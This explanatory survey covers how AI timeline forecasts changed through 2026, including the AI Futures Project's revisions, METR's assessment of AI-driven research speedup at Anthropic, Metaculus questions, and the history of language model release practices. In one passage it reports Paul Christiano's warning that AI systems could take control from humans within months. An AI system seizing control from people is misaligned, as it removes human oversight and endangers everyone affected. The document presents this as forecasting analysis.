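AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI back several years. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. The first two are rough conversions of the probabilities he gave for 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. His median reached 2027 when he joined OpenAI in 2022. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in July 2022, after he had badly underestimated scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. By January 2024 it was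 2038, probably because of GPT-4 and other progress that was faster than he had expected.

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The title refers to the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Lifland and another colleague had persuaded him that models would still lack important abilities when they scored well on benchmarks. Lifland had moved his from 2032 to 2031 because the group's forecasting models gave early dates for a superhuman coder.

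| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Old median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 |
| April 2025 | AGI | Lifland | 2032 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
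| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Brendan Halstead | none | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | about the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | about 2030 | 2027 |

The old medians in the winter rows date from April 2025, but both men had already moved partway to their new medians during the summer and autumn. The Guardian, the Independent and others made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with results from the new model or with Kokotajlo's new median.

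Most of the delay came from correcting the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions using Lifland's median inputs. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model left out diminishing returns, so doubling research effort would have doubled the pace of progress forever, even as good ideas became harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated the help from early systems. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. Changes to other inputs, mostly about the time horizon, added the remaining year.

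The authors said these corrections had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. Kokotajlo still felt that an automated coder was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the forecasting model and added a year for caution. The delay is therefore weak evidence that AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than they had expected.

The next revision relied more on events. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. These cuts rested on measurements, since METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also lowered his required horizon from three years to one, but this was a judgment about one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him. In the simple calculation above, his two changes would bring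 the date forward by 24 months, from 66 months away to 42. His actual median moved by about 18 months.

By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon, because it was unclear how long a horizon would correspond to an automated coder or how fast the horizon's growth would accelerate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version of their forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028.

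That result depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed about it gave an average estimate of 4. Assuming a current uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, while assuming 4 moves it to September 2027.

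The forecasters also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. But each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams. They described their dates as only slightly earlier, although Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved by about six months. Their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown.

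Medians don't show much of the remaining disagreement. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

### The November revision and METR's evidence

The group's forecasts changed much more in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been 2031 in December 2025, so it moved about four years earlier in less than eleven months.

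Their most important new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

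METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. One way to get 1.7 is to take 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Speeding up research that much is a larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments, so its overall pace normally rises by less than productivity does. The authors estimated that this speedup put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Earlier in the year, they had estimated that events were moving at about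 65% of the scenario's pace. Uplift had then lagged furthest behind, and a critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts had pointed out that their own figure for it was only 17% of what they had predicted.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the speedup into a date. A straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May. Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so if those data are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

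Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes METR's cautions about the data. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes that slowness less likely, at least for the industry as a whole. It found that reasoning models had already sped up progress on three of four measures by April 2026. The 80% share is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

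Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

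In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from Anthropic's figures on merged code that AI was more than doubling the effective output of each Anthropic researcher. He presented this as his own opinion and said that some colleagues disagreed.

The evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is fairly strong, since even the low end of the benchmark interval is 1.5. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. But the forecast for 2027 also requires that AI be the main cause and that its contribution keep growing. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it said it was not confident in the result.

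### Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI. In January 2020 a user called Anthony posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The target is a single system that can do a set of tasks most college graduates would find easy and explain how it did them. The tasks include solving the math section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

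Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August with a harder target. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, do well in every subject on MMLU and solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark. APPS came out in 2021, so the conditions must have changed after the question opened, and the earliest forecasts were for a somewhat different target.

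According to a copy of the rules on the prediction market Manifold, the harder question can be settled by a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the conditions, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. A system could therefore count without anyone having seen it build the car.

The table gives median dates at several points. The 2020 figures come from The Decoder and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and the early 2026 figures come from pages saved by the Longterm Wiki.

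| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 50 years away | The Decoder, 80,000 Hours |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
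| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The table leaves out the fastest change on the easier question. According to The Decoder, the median date for weakly general AI fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. It has since moved later. In December 2024, forecasters expected weakly general AI in two years, or about December 2026. In July 2026, they expected it in 14 months, or about September 2027, which is about nine months later than the earlier forecast.

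The Metaculus date for general AI moved three years later during 2025 and most of the way back by July 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later and then earlier over roughly the same period. Metaculus users read the same news and can read the AI Futures Project's posts, so the similar movement isn't independent confirmation. The number of forecasters on the general AI question also rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,900 in July 2026, so newcomers may account for some of the movement.

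The forecasters were still very unsure. In July 2026 the middle half of the combined forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Some of that range may reflect doubt about when a robot will assemble the car rather than about language models.

### Other revisions, and later dates

METR's report led other forecasters to reconsider. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026. In spring 2026, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In November he extrapolated from Anthropic's data on the share of its research done by AI, and found that AI might do nearly all of it by the end of 2027.

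Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave three days of lectures and a long interview that month. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take control from humans within six to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until safety and security are much better. His warning describes a possibility rather than a median date, so it doesn't show how far his central forecast moved.

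Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. Measurements of past progress are noisy, and when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the predicted date. He also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this kind of speedup, so people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have done so earlier. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project makes little practical difference, since forecasters at 45% and 55% would have much the same reasons to prepare.

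Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for much later dates, and in 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045. He doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development without far more computing power for experiments, and he thought long real-world projects might prove much harder for AI than reasoning. METR's findings are some evidence against his first argument, because Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. They bear less on his second, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

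## Why forecasts moved after 2022

Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and many individual forecasters also moved their dates earlier. They may have changed their minds because of new models, but they may also have copied one another, and the people surveyed may have been different or been asked differently. Each explanation would produce a different pattern in the data.

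### Revisions before ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Several well-known forecasters had already made large revisions by then.

| Forecast | Median dates before ChatGPT | Median dates after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, transformative AI | about 2050 (2020), 2040 (August 2022) | |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AGI | about 2070 (2018), 2030 (end of 2020) | 2028 (April 2025) |
| Eli Lifland, AGI | 2060 (2021), 2050 (July 2022) | 2038 (January 2024), 2031 (April 2025) |
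| AI Impacts surveys, HLMI | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |

Cotra wrote the most detailed explanation of an early revision. In 2020, as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, she published a report on "biological anchors". It used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It then forecast when someone could afford that much computing power. By August 2022, her median forecast had moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

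Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) lists seven reasons for the change in her forecast, in rough order of importance. First, she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She had assumed that AI would need to automate most scientific work, but now thought that automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. Second, such systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks comes sixth. She had not followed benchmarks closely and thought she might be giving them too little weight.

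Most of her revision therefore came from rethinking the problem rather than from seeing new models. Part of it came from changing the target to an easier milestone, which should arrive sooner.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the disputed assumptions in Cotra's report held up, even though its predicted date for transformative AI now looks far too late. Small errors in growth rates can make a forecast miss by that much. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result about every 2.5 years. A reader of her later update pointed to a study of image recognition that had found a halving every 16 months. Over ten years, the slower rate gives a 16-fold improvement and the faster one about 180-fold. Cotra had chosen the slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative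 system that doesn't exist yet.

Benchmark results mattered more to Lifland, who had badly underestimated them. But the jump on MATH seems to have had little effect on researchers in general. Google published the result on June 30, 2022, during an AI Impacts survey that ran from June 12 to August 3. The survey's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was almost the same as in 2016. Some respondents had already answered by June 30, and others may not have heard about the result.

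### Evidence from new models

If researchers changed their forecasts because of new models, the dates should have moved most for work that language models can do. Grace and colleagues asked about four occupations in both 2022 and 2023, and the results mostly fit this pattern. The table covers respondents who were given fixed probabilities and named a year for each.

| Occupation | Reduction in expected wait for full automation (95% interval) |
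|---|---|
| AI researcher | 21.8 years (8.6 to 35.1) |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years (0.3 to 11.6) |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years (1.0 to 5.9) |
| Truck driver | −0.1 years (−2.7 to 2.4) |

Language models write code and draft papers, but they don't drive trucks. Forecasts of distant dates can shift by more years than forecasts of near ones, which helps explain why the forecast for truck drivers changed little. That doesn't explain why the forecast for AI researchers changed so much more than the one for surgeons, since respondents thought both jobs would be hard to automate.

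The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while forecasts for individual tasks moved one year earlier on average. This comparison is also affected by how much earlier each forecast could move. If researchers expected a task within five years, its forecast could not have moved up by 13.

Other answers in the survey changed little. The share of respondents who said their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. That share would probably have risen more if the models of 2023 had convinced researchers that their own areas were speeding up. Respondents also don't seem to have adopted Cotra's main argument. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

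Several experts said publicly that the new models had changed their minds. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, collected some of these statements in 2023. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, and said that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Many academics also told Cotra that GPT-4's programming and reasoning surprised them even after they had used ChatGPT. These statements help explain why forecasts moved, but people who were surprised are more likely to say so than people who weren't.

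According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast, OpenAI's reasoning models led many people in early 2025 to expect AGI sooner. Forecasts moved later again in the second half of the year, partly because reinforcement learning was proving to use computing power very inefficiently.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt explained why his forecast had changed. He thought GPT-5 probably owed little to better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. If time horizons kept doubling every 170 days, AI would need about four more years to do month-long tasks with 80% success. This made very early dates for AGI less likely. Redwood Research reports that in 2026 he went from expecting slower progress than in 2025 to expecting considerably faster progress, after seeing how much AI could do on large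 software projects.

### Different respondents or different questions

The four venues added in 2023 don't explain the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI date forecast by researchers from those venues differed by only a quarter of a year from the date forecast by researchers from the original two. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the two groups differed by 6.3 years, much less than the 48 years by which that date moved.

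Turnover within the original venues is harder to check. The 2022 survey put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies about 33% by 2047 if the chance rises in a straight line. The 2023 survey put it at 50% by 2047. If half of the 2023 respondents were newcomers and nobody else had changed their mind, the newcomers' average would have to be 67%, twice that of their colleagues. A gap that large should show up between newer and more experienced researchers, but time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2023. That comparison covers only about 200 people, so it could miss a modest difference but probably not one this large.

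Question wording explains very little of the change either, because AI Impacts hardly altered its questions. It did change how it handled answers of "never". In 2022 it replaced them with the latest year any other respondent gave, and in 2023 with 100 million years. That change could only have made the 2023 date later.

Wording matters more in forecasts by individuals, who often change what they are predicting when they revise a date. Cotra, for example, lowered her threshold, and the AI Futures Project has changed its milestones.

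### Imitation

Forecasters who copy one another should revise their forecasts at about the same time and in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the dates given by about a dozen prominent forecasters and finds this pattern. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

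But forecasts by people who read the same news would also move together. The chart makes the movements look more synchronized than they were because it rounds the forecasts to four points in time. FutureSearch also chose forecasters whose track records it considered the best, and many of them know one another's work.

Some forecasters have described the social pressure themselves. Cotra wrote in 2022 that most of her social group believed in early dates, and that she constantly heard her own dates criticized as too late but almost never as too early. She also felt pressure not to move, because a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable. In *Broad Timelines*, a forecaster mentions keeping their published probabilities close to their own view to avoid "deference cascades", in which people treat borrowed opinions as independent evidence. Giving others' views more weight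 would have made that forecaster's median slightly later.

Imitation among forecasters can raise or lower their forecasts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of Planned Obsolescence who checked the tournament's report found that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion. Cotra thought a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

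If respondents to the researcher survey were imitating others, they were most likely absorbing the public mood. Two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI appeared in 2023, a few months before the survey. Respondents expected HLMI sooner than before, but the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. If they had simply adopted the letters' message, they should have become more worried. The drop suggests that they did not adopt all of the letters' views, but it doesn't rule out imitation.

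Metaculus doesn't always follow the best-known forecasters. In September 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that the Metaculus median for AGI was February 2033, more than two years later than its July median. Kokotajlo and Lifland had just moved their dates earlier.

New evidence best explains why researchers' forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023. Imitation probably also contributed among the small group of people who publish their forecast dates, but nobody has measured how much.

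### The coherence test

A long run of revisions in one direction may mean that forecasters are learning too slowly. The argument rests on a rule of probability. If *p* is a forecaster's probability today and *p*′ is the probability they will give next year, then today's figure should equal the average of next year's possible figures:

*p* = E[*p*′]

Someone who says 30% today but expects to say 40% on average next year should already be saying 40%.

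The rule allows a forecaster to expect a rise, as long as the less likely fall would be larger. Suppose the forecaster at 30% thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's evidence will raise their figure to 40%. In the other 40% of cases, the figure must fall to 15%, because 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30. Several small revisions in the same direction are therefore normal.

A coherent forecaster who gives an event probability *p* has at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever raising that forecast to a higher value *q*. If the forecast reached *q* more often than that, the event would have to happen more often than *p* implied. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone whose estimate of the risk from AI goes from 0.1% to 10% in a year. A coherent forecaster has at most a 1% chance of making that change, and he advises people in that position to "just say 'oops'" rather than defend their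 old view.

The revisions around 2022 were much less extreme. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. A coherent forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a 43% chance of such a rise. For the 2022 survey, the straight line used above gives a 27% chance of HLMI by 2042. The 2024 survey gives 50%, and the limit for that rise is 54%. A reasonable person could have made even the 18-year shift in the median after some surprising news. The survey comparison is only approximate, because each survey averages the answers of different people.

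Forecast dates should move later as time passes without the event, so the test needs to adjust for this. If *F* is the probability a forecaster gave to the period that has now passed, their new median is the date by which the old forecast reached (1 + *F*)/2. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and 50% by 2061. A gamma curve through those points puts about 6% of the probability before mid-2022. If respondents in 2022 had learned nothing new, they should have named the year when the curve reaches 53%, which is about 2064. They named 2060, which is one year earlier than the 2016 date but about four years earlier than the adjusted one. That is still a small change, and the FAOL date moved later.

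The number of revisions in one direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland's AGI median moved earlier four times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would go the same way one time in eight. Other forecasters had similar runs, but they were responding to the same models, so their runs are not independent.

The revisions of 2025 and 2026 went in both directions, which is evidence that forecasters were not simply slow to learn. They may instead have overreacted. A forecaster who regularly moves from 50% to 30% and back to 50%, ending up no more certain than before, is probably giving too much weight to the latest news. Most of the AI Futures Project's shift to later dates in 2025 came from correcting its forecasting model, so the swing is weak evidence of how its members respond to news. The FutureSearch post ends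 with its author admitting to a sense of which way the next revision will go, which by the rule above is a reason to revise now.

### Whether test scores measure useful work

Experts can be surprised by test scores and still expect general AI to be far away. The LEAP panel badly underestimated scores on a coding benchmark in late 2025, yet in spring 2026 its experts' median date for AGI was 2050. These views are consistent if the experts think high scores are poor evidence that a model can do a job.

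Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of general AI by 2040, and a benchmark score then jumps unexpectedly. If they think the jump was twice as likely in a world where general AI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise from 30:70 to 60:70, or a chance of about 46%. If they think the jump was equally likely either way, the chance stays at 30%, however surprising the score was.

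Ege Erdil expects general AI much later than Lifland does. The two can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores imply, which Epoch AI identifies as a crucial difference between them. Even the problems in RE-Bench are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

A randomized trial by METR strongly supported this doubt. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning, who were paid for accuracy, predicted cuts of nearly 40%. The developers took 19% longer with AI. Afterward they still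 believed it had made them about 20% faster, so people's impressions of how useful AI is may be as unreliable as benchmarks.

The trial studied a small group using tools from early 2025, and AI has since become much better at long software tasks. METR's later experiment and its assessment of Anthropic both point to a speedup of uncertain size.

Revenue is also evidence against the doubters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models were becoming impressive as quickly as people with early dates predicted, but useful only as quickly as people with late dates predicted. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 forecasting survey mostly supports him, except perhaps on AI companies' revenue, which was nearly twice the median forecast. Customers don't usually pay that much for models that only do well on tests. But revenue can grow quickly when many people use AI for small parts of their work, so high revenue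 doesn't show that AI can replace whole occupations.

The doubt was easier to defend in 2025 than at the end of 2026. It remains strongest for work outside software and mathematics, where success is harder to check and data is scarcer. Epoch AI suggests that the survey's respondents predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmark results partly because they had fewer good figures to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more.

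## How language models have been released since 2018

Predictions about release can be checked against what each developer published, who could use it and when. There was little to predict in 2018, when Google and OpenAI put the parameters of BERT and the first GPT online for anyone to download. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019.

### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI published a paper and a smaller version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing.

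The company called this an experiment. It knew that other groups could build a similar model, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. In May it released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. It released the 774-million-parameter version in August. The full model followed on November 5, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

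By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none of them had made a full-size version public. The company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had also held back their largest models. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. Later that month, however, two students at Brown University published a full-size replica, and by November other developers had released even larger models.

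Meanwhile, OpenAI's partners studied how people might misuse GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. This made OpenAI more cautious. In a later survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show that the staged release worked, because OpenAI would have seen the same thing if the model had never been very dangerous.

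### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI had delayed publishing GPT-2's weights, and it didn't publish GPT-3's. It described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and launched an API on June 11, at first only for customers it accepted into a private test. It also reviewed each product built on GPT-3 before the product could go live.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were too large for most organizations to run, so an API would let smaller businesses use them. Finally, OpenAI could cut off anyone who used GPT-3 to cause harm. The company removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries in November 2021, and OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards.

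In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of the third reason. It and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI would never have seen the hackers if they had been running the models on their own computers. The example shows that a developer can police its own service, but not how much harm this prevented, since the hackers may have moved to an open-weight model.

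### Three open replies in 2022

Several groups objected that a few companies now controlled the largest language models, and in 2022 three of them published alternatives.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, released the weights and code of a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3, along with partly trained copies saved every 1,000 training steps (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*). It had already published the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection it used for training. The researchers argued that outsiders need large models to study AI safety, because many important properties don't appear in small ones. They also doubted that keeping weights private was enough to prevent misuse. The quick replication of GPT-2 supports this doubt, though GPT-3 cost far more to copy.

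In May 2022, Meta followed with a larger but less open release, described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). It released models with up to 66 billion parameters, but gave the 175-billion-parameter version, the same size as GPT-3, only to researchers in universities, government, civil society or industry who requested it. Meta also published its code and a logbook of the training run, during which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The team wanted others to be able to reproduce its research, and thought a wider group of people should help define the risks and harms of language models.

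BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, followed in July. BigScience, a collaboration that more than 1,200 people had joined, built it with computing power from a French public grant. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, complained that the cost and secrecy of large models had excluded most researchers, and that most of the models worked mainly in English. Their model covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it, under a license that prohibits certain uses.

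### Method details, code, data and weights

A developer can publish how it trained a model without publishing the model, or the reverse. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, summarizes his case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, which treat these decisions separately. Seven of the nine met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which requires that a model predicts text, uses its whole network for every word and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-NeoX-20B was too small to qualify.

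He looked at four things a developer can publish: method details, training code, training data and weights. Method details are the model's design, the training process and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step.

All nine developers published details of their methods. Four published their training code, and only EleutherAI released its complete training data. Before OPT-175B, the weights of GPT-3-like models were available only inside the companies that built them. Cottier thinks companies described their methods partly to make their results credible and partly because the researchers they wanted to hire care about publishing.

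BLOOM has a reputation as a fully open model, and Irene Solaiman put it at the open end of her scale of release. However, Cottier notes that BigScience had not published the finished training dataset, although the dataset drew on public sources.

He also estimated how much each kind of disclosure helped others catch up. Publishing all the settings for a model like GPT-3 would save someone copying it about 8% of the computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings, which may have saved it a month. The lack of public training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of suitable data by about four weeks. Meta had more engineers, and the lack of code delayed it by only about two weeks. These are one researcher's rough guesses, and some of the ranges are wide. For example, EleutherAI could have saved anywhere from zero to three months by using GPT-3's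 settings.

Money seems to have been a larger obstacle. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that two years later the cost had fallen to $1.7 million for OPT-175B, largely because chips had improved. Google and DeepMind could easily afford such a run and had the staff and data for it, but he argues that they didn't know a model this large would be so useful. They learned this from OpenAI's published results, so keeping the weights private did little to hold back OpenAI's strongest rivals.

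According to Rethink Priorities, running BLOOM for a day on rented computers cost about $240 and produced about 150 million words, while the same amount of text from GPT-3's API cost about $4,000. But setting BLOOM up might take an excellent computer science graduate three months. OpenAI was therefore right that an API would be easier for small organizations, though anyone who needed a great deal of text had reason to want the weights.

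### GPT-4 and what the leading companies publish now

OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, the makeup of its training data and the training method. The company cited both competition and safety but did not say which mattered more. The decision doesn't show this either, because both were reasons for secrecy.

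The report confirms that GPT-4 was trained on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. It also describes how OpenAI predicted some of the model's results by extrapolating from much smaller models. The charts give computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 needed. OpenAI also published many test results and a long account of the risks, and it planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how much to disclose.

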